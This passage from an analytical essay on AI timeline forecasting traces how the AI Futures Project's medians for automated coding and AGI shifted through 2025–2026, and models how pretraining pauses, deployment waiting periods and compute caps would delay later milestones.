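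The methods also gave similar AC dates, which struck Kokotajlo because he had guessed the parameters separately, without working out the results beforehand. The agreement is a little reassuring, but it's weaker evidence than three independent forecasts. The same people chose all the parameters, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged that they might have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Lifland saw results from the simple uplift rule before he set his uplift numbers. All three methods also use the same compute and staff schedules, which nobody had updated since December 2025, so an error there would move all three dates together. By November, Lifland and colleagues were describing the speedup from AI as very unexpected.

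The forecasters corrected one such shared error in August. The model had assumed that AI was progressing only as fast as people could have advanced it without AI's help. By mid-2026 AI was helping noticeably, so effective compute was growing faster than the model assumed, and each observed gain in time horizon had taken more effective compute than the model estimated. The old version therefore underestimated how much effective compute an AC would need, so its AC date was too early.

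### Why training runs slow takeoff

Many software improvements only take effect when a company trains a new AI with them. The AI Futures Model has simulated these training runs since August 2026. Before then, it applied every improvement to the company's best AI immediately.

This matters most when progress is fast, and hardly at all at the pace of 2025. Suppose a training run takes two months and uses only the methods available when it began. If software efficiency doubles every year, the finished model has about 11% less effective compute than the latest methods would give. If it doubles every month, the model has 75% less. Since that model then helps with the research, the loop runs more slowly than the old equations implied. The change lengthened takeoff under both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's settings and made very fast takeoffs less likely.

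Gould and Bostock used this version of the model for their simulation of waiting periods.

Halstead suspects that the model leaves out other research steps that can't be hurried, so in a quarter of his simulations he sets a six-month minimum on the time from AC to top-expert-dominating AI. In three quarters of his simulations he also caps that time at two, five or ten years, because the model ignores AI's help in designing and making chips. Both adjustments make the length of takeoff depend less on whatever caused an early lag.

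### METR's eight-parameter model

Kwa's own model has eight parameters, where the AI Futures Model has 33. It leaves out time horizons and doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, so it forecasts the automation of AI research but not the takeoff that follows. It consists of two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × [log(C × S) − log E₅₀])

f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, L is the number of human staff, C is compute, and S is software efficiency, as before. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so the labor per remaining task is L / (1 − f). The exponents α and ζ measure the returns to labor and compute. E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, σ is the S-shaped function 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), and v sets how quickly capability turns into automation. Going from 50% to 73% automation requires e^(1/v) times as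 much effective compute, a factor between 4.5 and 67 for the values of v that METR uses.

Several assumptions are deliberately cautious. AI approaches 100% of the work but never reaches it, and work on one task can't replace work on another. With 90% of tasks automated, research labor is 10 times as productive. In the AI Futures Model, automating 90% of coding tasks at no cost would give about 32 times the coding labor, because it allows a little substitution between tasks. But the assumption that labor and compute multiply together favors earlier dates, since it puts no ceiling on what more of either can achieve.

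Kwa started from January 2026, with software efficiency growing fivefold a year and AI doing between 25% and 50% of research tasks. He assumed that compute grows 2.6-fold a year and staff double every year until 2029, and that both grow more slowly after that. The median date for 99% automation is in the second half of 2032 or slightly before. In most simulations, research output in 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level.

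The date is most sensitive to v and β. With β at 0.9, near the top of its range, 99% automation moves to 2034. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. But he spent only about 15 hours on the work and didn't put much weight on the exact date. The model can't really be tested on the past because AI did so little of the research before 2025.

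The model turns out to be closely related to the uplift rule. If uplift is 1 / (1 − f), the second equation becomes

uplift − 1 = (C × S / E₅₀)^v

so the remainder doubles steadily as long as effective compute grows at a steady rate. With compute growing 2.6-fold and software fivefold, effective compute grows 13-fold a year, and the remainder doubles every 5 to 14 months, depending on v. Kokotajlo's five months is at the fast end of this range. Some of the difference is to be expected, since he was estimating uplift for coding alone and Kwa for all AI research.

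In this model, too, how much of a delay carries forward depends on its cause. Suppose software stood still for three months in early 2026, while chips and staff kept arriving on schedule. The growth rate of software depends on those inputs divided by S^β, so a company with worse software improves it faster because it still has easier discoveries to make. With values from the middle of Kwa's ranges, only about a day of the delay is left by 2032. Even with the values that give the strongest feedback, less than two weeks remain when AI reaches 99%.

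A lag in how useful AI is at a given capability can cause a longer delay later. If AI needs more effective compute than Kwa assumed for each share of the work, so that the remainder of uplift in January 2026 was half as large, AI is one doubling behind. With a middle value for v, that doubling takes about nine months at the pace of 2026. By the early 2030s, when compute is growing more slowly, producing the missing effective compute takes over a year. The pass-through is then about 1.5, compared with close to zero for lost software progress.

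## Why did the authors' medians move by years?

AI progress was about three months behind the scenario at the end of 2025. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about two and a half years later than in April 2025, and Lifland's was about three and a half years later. The lag explains only a small part of these shifts. Most of the movement came from corrections to the models and new guesses about their inputs, and much of it reversed during 2026. Dividing the shifts by the lag would therefore overstate the lag's effect, because it would attribute ten months or more of AGI delay to each month of lag.

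| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo: coding | Kokotajlo: AGI | Lifland: coding | Lifland: AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (SC) | 2028 | 2030 (SC) | 2031 |
| July 2025 | – | – | – | 2033 |
| August 2025 | – | End of 2029 | – | – |
| November 2025 | – | 2030 | – | 2035 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Late 2029 (AC) | December 2030 | Early to mid-2032 (AC) | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 (AC) | About mid-2029 | Mid-2030 (AC) | About mid-2033 |
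| August 2026 | November 2027 (AC) | – | January 2030 (AC) | – |

AGI here means top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), and a year without a month means the middle of that year. The AGI dates for April 2026 are approximate, because the AI Futures Project reported only that both had moved earlier by about a year and a half. Halstead published his first forecast in August 2026, with a median of January 2029 for the Automated Coder (AC).

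The coding columns switch from the superhuman coder (SC) to AC, an easier milestone, in December 2025, so the table understates how far the coding forecasts slipped that year. The August forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Before then, the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its dates allowed for a slowdown. Its documentation implied that they did, but some forecasters assumed they did not.

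### What the newspapers compared

In its January 2026 clarification, the AI Futures Project distinguishes three easily confused numbers: the most likely year, the median, and the date the model gives when every parameter is set to its median. The last two can differ a good deal because the model's parameters interact.

Several news outlets made two other mistakes besides comparing the scenario's most likely year with the new model's output. The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the forecasters had been confident about 2027. Four outlets, including the Washington Post, attributed the default dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, but they came from Lifland's settings. The AI Futures Project changed the default to Kokotajlo's settings. It reported in the comments on the post that it had written to each publication's contact address, and that the only one to reply had denied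 any error.

The confusion persisted into October 2026, when Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 in January 2026. His median was 2027 until early 2025, 2028 when the scenario came out, and December 2030 by that January. No forecast in his published series gives 2034. By October he had also moved his dates earlier twice, so the article would have misled readers about both the direction and the size of his latest changes.

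The scenario's own date is harder to classify than the clarification suggests. On AXRP in August 2026, Lifland said that people could debate whether it was the median or the mode, and that the team had tried to write down what they thought was most likely.

A move of two or three years is also small compared with earlier shifts in the two men's forecasts. Lifland's median for AGI was 2060 in 2021, 2050 in 2022 and 2038 in January 2024. By April 2025 he had moved it another seven years earlier, partly because early versions of the timelines model gave earlier dates than he had expected.

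### Five years in the model, seven months from the data

The largest single change was to the model. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project compared its new model with the time-horizon version of the old one, using Lifland's central settings in both. The old model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth in the time horizon accelerates, and in September 2028 if it doesn't. The new model put it in December 2031, about five years later than the first date and three and a quarter years later than the second. The group's breakdown of the five-year difference falls roughly into three kinds of cause.

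| Change | Added delay | Kind of cause |
|---|---|---|
| The 80% time horizon grew more slowly than the old settings implied | 0.6 years | Observed progress |
| Other new parameter estimates, mostly about the time horizon | 0.4 years | Judgment |
| Slower expected growth in compute and staff | 1 year | Judgment |
| Less speedup from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years | Model |
| Experiments now need chips as well as researchers | 1 year | Model |

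Changes to the model's structure account for three years of the five-year shift. Slow progress in 2025 accounts for about seven months.

The two years in the fourth row arise because the new model properly accounts for diminishing returns to software research and uses a lower estimate of how much AI will help on the way to the superhuman coder. About half of the drop in that estimate is due to the bug that titotal found, and the other half is due to an assumption that the forecasters now consider too optimistic.

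Even the seven-month shortfall is uncertain. It is based only on the 80% time horizon, so it leaves out a strong result at 50% success from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario two months later, they found that the 80% horizon was not behind a central run of the old model. Either the shortfall had been smaller than seven months or newer measurements had removed it.

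The forecasters concluded that the modeling changes had shifted their views more than the new evidence had. Fixing the model's faults would have moved its date by years even if AI had kept exactly to the scenario's schedule in 2025, so pass-through can't be estimated by dividing the shift in the modeled date by the measured lag.

### Why the forecasters moved less than the model

Lifland's median for full coding automation moved by about two years in 2025, from 2030 to early or mid-2032. The April model's benchmarks-and-gaps version, the one he trusted more, put the superhuman coder in December 2028, and he added about a year and a half for mistakes he hadn't found. The new model gave him an AC median of late 2030, and he again added about a year and a half, this time partly because companies might run short of training data.

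His allowance for error was therefore about the same both times, and his forecast moved roughly as far as the forecast from the version of the model he relied on. The five-year figure is much larger because it starts from the fastest version of the old model and ends at the superhuman coder, which comes about a year after the AC.

Lifland's median for TED-AI was a year and a half earlier than the new model's. He thought the model's takeoff was too slow because it leaves out AI's help with designing chips and automating the wider economy. The medians for AC and TED-AI were more than five years apart in the model, but less than three years apart in his own forecast. Although nothing in principle links his two adjustments, the time he added before AC did not carry over to TED-AI at all.

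Kokotajlo mostly adopted the model's dates because he suspected that his own intuition was wrong. His intuition in December 2025 was that events would follow much the same sequence as in AI 2027, "just maybe taking a year or two longer to play out", and he found it hard to believe that the AC was more than five years away. He kept the model's median but spread the probability more widely, with a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050.

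The earlier moves also had mixed causes. In July 2025, Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033, citing corrections to the old model and METR's finding that AI had slowed programmers down. His change in November came from preliminary results of the new model. He did not mention a missed date in the scenario in either case.

### Eighteen months earlier in April 2026

In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median for the AC moved about a year and a half earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The model's structure was largely unchanged, and almost all of the shift came from two parameters, the current doubling time of the time horizon and the horizon that an AC needs.

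Kokotajlo cut the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. The total wait is proportional to the doubling time, so the wait also falls by 27%. Late 2029 was about 47 months away when he made his December forecast, so this brings the date forward by roughly a year.

Lowering the required horizon from three working years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at four months per doubling. Together, the two changes add up to about 19 months, close to the actual move.

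The second saving was probably smaller than six months, because the last doublings before the AC go faster in the model. In a comment on the update, Lifland calculated the effect of changing Kokotajlo's settings to his own one at a time.

| Kokotajlo's April 2026 settings | AC arrives |
|---|---|
| Unchanged: doubling time of 4 months, requirement of 1 year | June 2028 |
| Doubling time of 4.5 months | October 2028 |
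| Doubling time of 4.5 months, requirement of 125 years | December 2029 |

Going from one year to 125 years takes seven doublings but adds only 14 months, an average of two months per doubling. At that rate, 1.6 doublings add a little over three months. The doubling time has a much stronger effect. Lengthening it by half a month delays the AC by four months, so shortening it by a month and a half should bring the AC forward by about a year, in line with the rougher calculation.

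The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gives three reasons for the shorter doubling time: METR had revised its measurements and found a faster trend, new models had continued the fast growth seen since 2024, and the forecasters had looked again at the existing data. Only the new models were a further observation of AI progress, since METR's revision changed the estimate of what had already happened.

Kokotajlo lowered the requirement by judgment, after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him and he concluded that an AI could take over coding with a shorter horizon than he had thought. This kind of change doesn't fit neatly into any of the three causes. A forecaster who works with a new model can learn that AI has advanced, that the target is closer than it looked, or both, and no measurement separates the two.

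The forecasters also cited evidence from outside the tests. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Researchers at AI companies were still predicting automated research sooner than the forecasters were. The forecasters gave these predictions a little weight, because if nobody at the companies had expected an AC by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then.

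Lifland's median moved by a similar amount, from early 2032 to mid-2030, and was then two years later than Kokotajlo's. The settings in the table explain about 18 months of that gap. According to Lifland's comment, published by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo thinks an AC can get by with a lower success rate and shorter tasks, partly because of how he counts work that many people do in parallel. Lifland attributed the rest of the gap mainly to different gut feelings about where coding agents were heading.

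Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagree about takeoff, for reasons unrelated to the lag. Kokotajlo expects AI's research taste to improve faster, so he sets the parameter for it at 3.0, while Lifland uses 2.1. Using Lifland's value with the rest of Kokotajlo's settings lengthens the time from AC to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. This moves the superintelligence date by nine months, three times the lag at the end of 2025.

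### Why August 2026 changed little

The August update moved Kokotajlo's median for the AC by about seven months, to November 2027, and Lifland's by about half a year, to January 2030. The forecasters called this a slight change, and it was small compared with the previous two. In the meantime, they had replaced much of the method by adding revenue and coding uplift, which they had wanted to use in December but lacked data for.

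The new methods could have moved the dates by years, but their results were close to those based on the time horizon. The model's forecast already includes a stronger AI every few months, so a new release changes the dates only if it is better or worse than the trend. One of the corrections that Halstead and the others made to the code accounted for the help AI was already giving, and it pushed the AC date later.

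Kokotajlo treated the comparison with AI 2027 as another forecasting method, alongside the three in the model. Stretching the scenario's dates makes sense only if reality is following roughly the same path. He thought it still was, so he took the mid-2027 date implied by the 75% pace as a forecast of the AC.

He gave this result very little weight. It moved his median one month earlier than his model's, because even a slowed-down AI 2027 was faster than the model. This is the only place where the measured pace directly enters his forecast.

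Kokotajlo found it interesting that this method agreed with the other three. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the calculation of the pace already includes uplift, revenue and the time horizon. If the forecasters have misjudged uplift, for example, they will get both the pace and the uplift-based date wrong. The scaled scenario also keeps the original's proportions, which rest on the authors' judgment in 2024 and 2025.

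The ranges around the August medians differ far more than the medians do.

| August 2026 forecast for the AC | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Halstead thought the model was too confident. He lowered the chance it gave him of an AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. One reason was that he wasn't sure AI's judgment and reliability would improve as fast as its technical skill. If they don't, companies will still need people to check the work, and uplift will grow more slowly than the trend suggests.

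The ranges also help explain why modest evidence can move medians by years. In December 2025 Lifland put a 10% chance on an AC by mid-2027 and a 50% chance on one by mid-2032. The 40 percentage points in between cover five years, or 8 points a year on average, so an 8-point change in his probability of an AC by a given date moves his median by about a year. In Kokotajlo's August forecast, the same 40 points cover only ten months, so an 8-point change moves the median by about two months. Lifland's 10% date hardly changed between December and August, while his median moved about two and a half years.

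### What an ordinary year did to the early dates

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reported his update as probabilities instead of medians. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, he cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. His probability for automation by the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%.

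In 2025, the 50% time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. But Greenblatt had thought it quite possible that companies would make much faster progress by greatly expanding reinforcement learning, and that AI would by then be completing eight-hour tasks half of the time. That hadn't happened. He also suspected that the faster growth might reflect a single jump in April, when OpenAI released o3.

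He then calculated that an early date would now require AI to double its horizon every 96 days, so that it could succeed at 80% of month-long tasks by the start of 2028. He expected doublings to take about 170 days, and gave AI perhaps a 25% chance of reaching that level in time. Even if it did, he thought it would probably need more than a year to automate research engineering, and then another three to 18 months to automate choosing what to research. That would leave too little time before 2029, unless someone made a large breakthrough.

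Bayes' rule gives much the same result with some simple, invented numbers. Suppose that a year like 2025 had a 50% chance of happening if full automation was coming before 2029, and a 90% chance otherwise. The probability of automation before 2029 then falls from 25% to

(0.25 × 0.5) / (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.9) ≈ 16%

and the probability for 2033 falls from 50% to about 44%. Both are within about a point of Greenblatt's figures. The later probability falls less because half of it came from dates between 2029 and 2033, which an ordinary 2025 does nothing to rule out.

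An ordinary year is evidence against the fastest paths but leaves the rest of the forecast nearly unchanged, so this argument doesn't delay events by a fixed number of months. Greenblatt's median probably moved by somewhat less than a year, while his chance of automation before 2029 fell by two fifths. He also saw a case for raising the 2033 probability, since another year of steady growth made the trend more trustworthy, but he thought the disappointment outweighed it.

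Kokotajlo talked with Greenblatt that month and broadly agreed with him. He put his median for AGI at the end of 2029, a year and a half later than his April median. It may have moved further than Greenblatt's because Kokotajlo had started with more probability on the early dates. Greenblatt listed two remaining disagreements. Kokotajlo put about 35% on time horizons accelerating sharply before they reach a month, while Greenblatt put 10 or 15% on it. Greenblatt also expected a longer gap between month-long test tasks and real research engineering.

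Epoch AI concluded from its survey that forecasters as a group had little reason to revise their views much after 2025, even though they had overestimated results on some benchmarks. Individuals with unusually high or low forecasts might have more reason to do so.

### Did the forecasts drift with the news?

Kokotajlo's coding median went from 2028 to late 2029, back to mid-2028 and then to November 2027. These shifts add up to more than three years, but the final median is less than a year from the first. It moved later after GPT-5 disappointed people and earlier after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed them, so the forecasts may simply have followed reactions to the latest release.

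A reader suggested to Greenblatt that OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap rather than as capable as possible, in which case it would be weak evidence about the pace of progress. Greenblatt replied, in the comments published by Redwood Research, that most of the change in his forecast had not come from GPT-5. He had used the release to write up what he had learned from the whole year.

The AI Futures Project explained the shifts in the subtitle of its April 2026 update, where it reminded readers that it had promised to update in both directions. That is a fair point, since a forecaster who only ever moved one way would be ignoring something, but a forecaster who overreacted to every release would also move both ways.

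A better defense is that Kokotajlo wrote down in advance what would change his mind. In December 2025 he said he would expect earlier dates if benchmark growth sped up or didn't slow, though he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. He would also expect earlier dates if AI revenue grew at least fourfold during 2026, and later dates if it grew twofold or less. By April benchmark growth had not slowed, and revenue was growing quickly. The direction of the April update followed from those rules, but the lower horizon requirement did not, and that is the part of the update most open to the charge.

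Kokotajlo also wrote in December that he had private information pointing to earlier dates and expected his next update to go that way. A forecaster can consistently expect a median to move earlier, although someone who expects to raise a probability later should raise it now. Suppose there is an 80% chance of mildly good news that would bring the median forward by six months, and a 20% chance of bad news that would push it back by several years. The median would then probably move earlier. However, Kokotajlo left his median unchanged while holding evidence that he thought pointed to earlier dates, which is harder to defend.

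New results alone did not drive the forecasts. Kokotajlo and Lifland read the same results and use the same model, yet their coding medians were about two years apart in April 2025 and a little more than two years apart in August 2026. The gap remained because the results had done little to settle what horizon or uplift an AC needs, or how fast research taste improves. The AI Futures Project said that a year of data should reduce the uncertainty on average, but could also increase it. If progress is slower than expected, the probability spreads over later years, when compute and staff grow more slowly and each further step takes longer.

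## What happens when a known delay is put into the model?

Nobody knows exactly what held AI back in 2025, so it is hard to say how much of the lag will carry over to later milestones. In late 2026, forecasters used the AI Futures Model to test proposals for slowing AI development by entering delays of known length and cause. The results show how such delays change the model's forecasts.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prompted the main tests with an essay on 30 November. He proposed that AI companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help develop later ones, and committed Anthropic to a 14-day wait as an experiment. Anthropic was also delaying a pretraining run, the long first stage of training, by six weeks.

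*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimated the effect of all three measures. Gould and Bostock simulated the two waits in the same group's latest takeoff model and reported the delay to superintelligence. The table's last column gives each simulated delay divided by the length of the pause or of a single wait.

| Measure | Milestone | Simulated delay | Pass-through |
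|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pause in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | 0.06 |
| 14-day wait | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | About 2 weeks | 1.0 |
| 14-day wait | Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | About 4 weeks | 2.0 |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | 2.6 |
| 60- to 90-day wait | SAR | About 2 months | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| 60- to 90-day wait | TED-AI | 3.5 to 5 months | 1.7 to 1.8 |
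| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | 2.1 |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, so small differences between rows mean little, but the difference between the pause and the waits is too large to dismiss. Each day of pause sets the forecast back by about an hour and a half, while each day added to the wait sets it back by up to two and a half days.

### Why the pause costs so little

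During the pause, Anthropic's researchers keep running experiments and improving their methods. The postponed run can then use six weeks of improvements, so the resulting AI arrives later but is more capable than the one originally planned. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls this store of unused improvements an algorithmic overhang. It is one reason the post recommends delaying the use of a new model rather than its training.

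Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pause. One possible reason is that the equation for effective compute lets better software raise the value of compute that a company used long ago. Still, even if the true delay were three times as long as the model's, the pass-through would be only about 0.2.

A complete stop causes a longer delay, though not necessarily one as long as the stop itself. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a company that stays at one level of capability while its compute keeps growing. The pause delays the next milestone by its full length, but it delays the end of takeoff by less, because the company resumes with more chips. Similarly, in the earlier example with growing inputs, losing three months delayed the runaway by 2.3 months.

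### Why a wait costs more than its own length

During a waiting period, research continues with the best AI that has already finished its wait, which Gould and Bostock describe as only slightly behind the newest one. They say this is why the delay is so short compared with the extra year or two Amodei had hoped to gain from slowing down. But a company that is always slightly behind keeps losing time, and loses more as progress speeds up.

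The simple feedback equation used earlier, dC/dt = f(C), needs only one change to include a wait of length w:

dC/dt = f(C(t − w))

The speed of research now depends on how capable AI was w months ago. If research is moving at speed f, the AI in use is about w × f behind the newest one. With f(C) = e^(kC), being that far behind makes research slower by a fraction of about k × w × f. Each further unit of progress would have taken 1/f, so it now takes about k × w longer, whatever the speed. Reaching capability C therefore takes

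w × k × C

longer in total. Since k × C is the natural logarithm of the speedup that AI has brought, a company loses roughly one waiting period each time AI makes its research another 2.7 times as fast.

The rule is accurate only for short waits. Solving the equation numerically for a two-month wait, again with k = 0.5, gives these delays. (The company may keep using whatever AI it has when the rule starts.)

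| Progress made, in years at 2025 speed | Months needed without a wait | Delay in months | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 15.2 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 18.6 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 22.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The example leaves out coding, research taste and chips, but its results closely resemble those of the full simulations. Its pass-through rises from one milestone to the next, as it does in the simulations from SAR to superintelligence, and falls as the wait gets longer. At the last level in the table, the pass-through is about 2.3 for a 14-day wait and 2.0 for a two-month wait. Gould and Bostock's figures for superintelligence are 2.6 and 2.1.

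The ratio falls because using out-of-date models sets research back most when progress is fast, and a long wait keeps progress from getting that fast. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) suggested letting companies do AI research only with models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. In the example, a nine-month wait delays the last level by about 13 months, a pass-through of 1.4.

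A wait also puts a ceiling on how sharply progress can accelerate. In the example, capability no longer becomes infinite at month 24, or at any later date. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives such a ceiling for a more general model, in which R measures how strongly AI progress feeds back into itself. When R is above 1, a small departure from the expected path grows over time. However productive the research is, it cannot grow faster than

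ln(R) / τ

where τ is the delay in the feedback. If R is 2 and the delay is two months, the departure needs at least two months to double. This is a result about small departures, and it doesn't imply that capability itself will keep growing.

The delay caused by a real wait would depend on which models it covers. Lifland assumed that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which he called a generous assumption. Amodei's proposal concerns significantly more capable models, and annawang's proposal covers a family of models only once one of its versions is substantially more capable than the last version that completed a wait. Under either proposal, a company could use smaller improvements immediately. The AI in use would then be less out of date than in the simulations, and the delay would be shorter.

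### Fewer chips for research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a different restriction, a cap on the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable, including compute for experiments, training runs and the AI agents that help with them. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

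This delay has no pass-through ratio because there is no lost period to divide it by, but it does imply a pace. In Larsen and Dean's illustrative example, an unrestricted company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities. Cutting that share to 15% leaves capabilities work with a little under a quarter of its earlier chips. The AI Futures Model raises experiment compute to the power 0.65, so if chips are the only bottleneck, the company completes experiments at about 39% of its earlier speed.

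That is roughly consistent with a delay of a year. Suppose the explosion would otherwise have come in July 2027, six months after the cap begins. A year's delay turns those six months into 18, so progress runs at a third of the original pace. The cap also takes chips away from training and AI coders, so a pace somewhat below 39% is plausible. The answer depends on the 64%, however, because a company that already spent less on capabilities would lose less.

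A cap is a lasting slowdown that works from the first day, while a waiting period does little until AI is speeding up research a good deal. elifland and romeo (2026; the forum names of Lifland and Dean) make the same distinction in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* and would ideally combine a cap with a waiting period. They also consider a freeze, which stops the feedback from getting stronger by barring companies from using any AI above a set capability for research. In the example, if a freeze took effect after the first year's worth of progress, the remaining four years' worth would take 29 months instead of about 13.

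### A forecast with slower compute growth

A cap takes chips away from research all at once, whereas a slowdown in investment would have a more gradual effect because the stock of chips would keep growing, but more slowly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gave two reasons in 2025 to expect such a slowdown. Larger projects take longer to go from first plans to finished product, and investors unsure of their returns will prefer to spend in stages.

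Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what that would do to time horizons. In their model, an AI's time horizon depends on its effective compute. Algorithms improve through experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of the algorithms, E is the compute spent on experiments, λ measures the returns to experiments, and β again sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. A's percentage growth rate eventually settles at λ/β times E's. Training compute, algorithmic efficiency and the time horizon then all grow at rates proportional to the growth rate of total research compute. If compute grows half as fast, a time horizon that used to double every seven months doubles every 14 months.

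This works only if each tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the time horizon by about the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but hardly at all in training methods. A single slope fitted both families well, and it implies that ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models, and they don't regard the evidence as decisive.

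In OpenAI's projections of its spending up to 2030, compute growth slows from about 2028. When the model uses these projections, AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half of the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For AI that succeeds 80% of the time, the delay is seven years.

The delays are that long because the harder milestone falls further into the slow period. Suppose a milestone is due at time T, compute growth slows at an earlier time s, and from then on the time horizon grows at a fraction q of its old rate. The milestone is late by

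(T − s) × (1/q − 1)

If growth slows to half its old rate, a milestone due one year after the slowdown begins arrives one year late, and one due three years after arrives three years late. An AI that is already three months behind when the slowdown begins reaches each later milestone six months after an AI that was on schedule at that point. Its delay doubles, which is a pass-through of 2. For milestones that come before the slowdown, the pass-through is still 1.

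Whitfill and colleagues tried changing two of their assumptions. When they counted researchers as well as compute, halving compute growth cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Allowing for diminishing returns to compute had a much larger effect, increasing the delay in reaching week-long tasks at 50% success from two years to seven.

Later events have weakened two of the forecast's assumptions. It starts from a seven-month doubling time, but by April 2026 the AI Futures Project was using 4 to 4.5 months, which puts more milestones before 2028. It also treats compute as the bottleneck in improving algorithms and leaves out the work that AI does. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, and that their results hold only until one begins. Their long delays are therefore a reasonable guide to a world in which AI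 adds little to research, but a poor guide to the takeoff in *AI 2027*.

### What the simulations take for granted

Every simulated delay is the difference between two runs of a model. An error that moves both runs by the same amount, such as a wrong estimate of the current time horizon, partly cancels out, but an error in the strength of the feedback does not, because a waiting period causes delay by weakening that feedback.

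*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes that strength. It starts from METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. It then argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute, and that counting this extra compute brings AI's share below 50%. If those shares apply to the logarithm of the speedup, then under the rule for short waits, a waiting period would cause at least a third less delay than it would on METR's figure, and a cap on compute would matter more.

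ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, changed the model's treatment of research taste. One kind of taste is the skill of choosing small experiments whose results will hold up at full scale. Another is the skill of judging whether a better test score makes an AI more useful in practice. In the AI Futures Model, research taste improves by three standard deviations for each year's worth of progress at the 2025 pace. The variant keeps that rate for the first kind but lowers it to half a standard deviation for the second, which is harder to check and so harder to train. TED-AI then arrives in February 2029. With the faster rate for both, it arrives in June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's own median of July 2027.

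Those 20 months come from one assumption about taste, and they are nearly five times the delay that Gould and Bostock found for a 60-day wait, so the exact number of days in such a result is not very reliable. The contrast between the pause and the wait is more reliable because it also appears in an example with only one equation.

The simulations also leave out how companies might respond. Annawang expects that if a waiting period also blocked the training of the next version, developers would submit fewer versions for testing. Each version would then be a bigger improvement, and the total delay could be quite different from the delay in a simulation with steady, small improvements.

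### Which of these does the lag of 2025 resemble?

A waiting period doesn't seem to explain the 2025 lag. Companies were slow to put new models to full use, but AI was contributing too little to research for that to matter much. Even in the scenario, AI made overall progress only about 25% faster by early 2026. The natural logarithm of 1.25 is 0.22, so by the rule for short waits, a two-month wait would have delayed progress by about two weeks by then. A three-month lag would have required the AI in use to be more than a year out of date.

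A cap on chips is a poor match too, because compute was mostly on schedule. The pretraining pause is a closer match, since research continued in 2025 but probably without a much larger training run. If companies had only postponed their larger runs, the measured lag would be mostly temporary.

The simulation delays one input by six weeks, whereas the three-month lag is a shortfall in results. Some of the recovery may have happened before anyone measured those results. Multiplying three months by 0.06 to get a five-day delay would therefore be a mistake. If the forecasters instead overestimated how capable AI would be with the methods and chips available, there would be no unused improvements to help progress recover, and the pass-through would be about 1 or higher.

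The 0.06 figure also comes from a simulated pause in the winter of 2026–27, when AI was already helping researchers improve software quickly. In 2025, software improved more slowly and progress depended more on compute, so six weeks without a larger run would probably have caused more than two or three days of delay.

How quickly the models of 2026 improved can show which of these explanations is right. If companies had only postponed training, the first large runs afterwards should have closed most of the gap within a few months. If AI research was harder than the forecasters had thought, the new models should have improved at the expected rate or more slowly, and the gap should have remained.

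## Did the acceleration of 2026 cancel the early lag?

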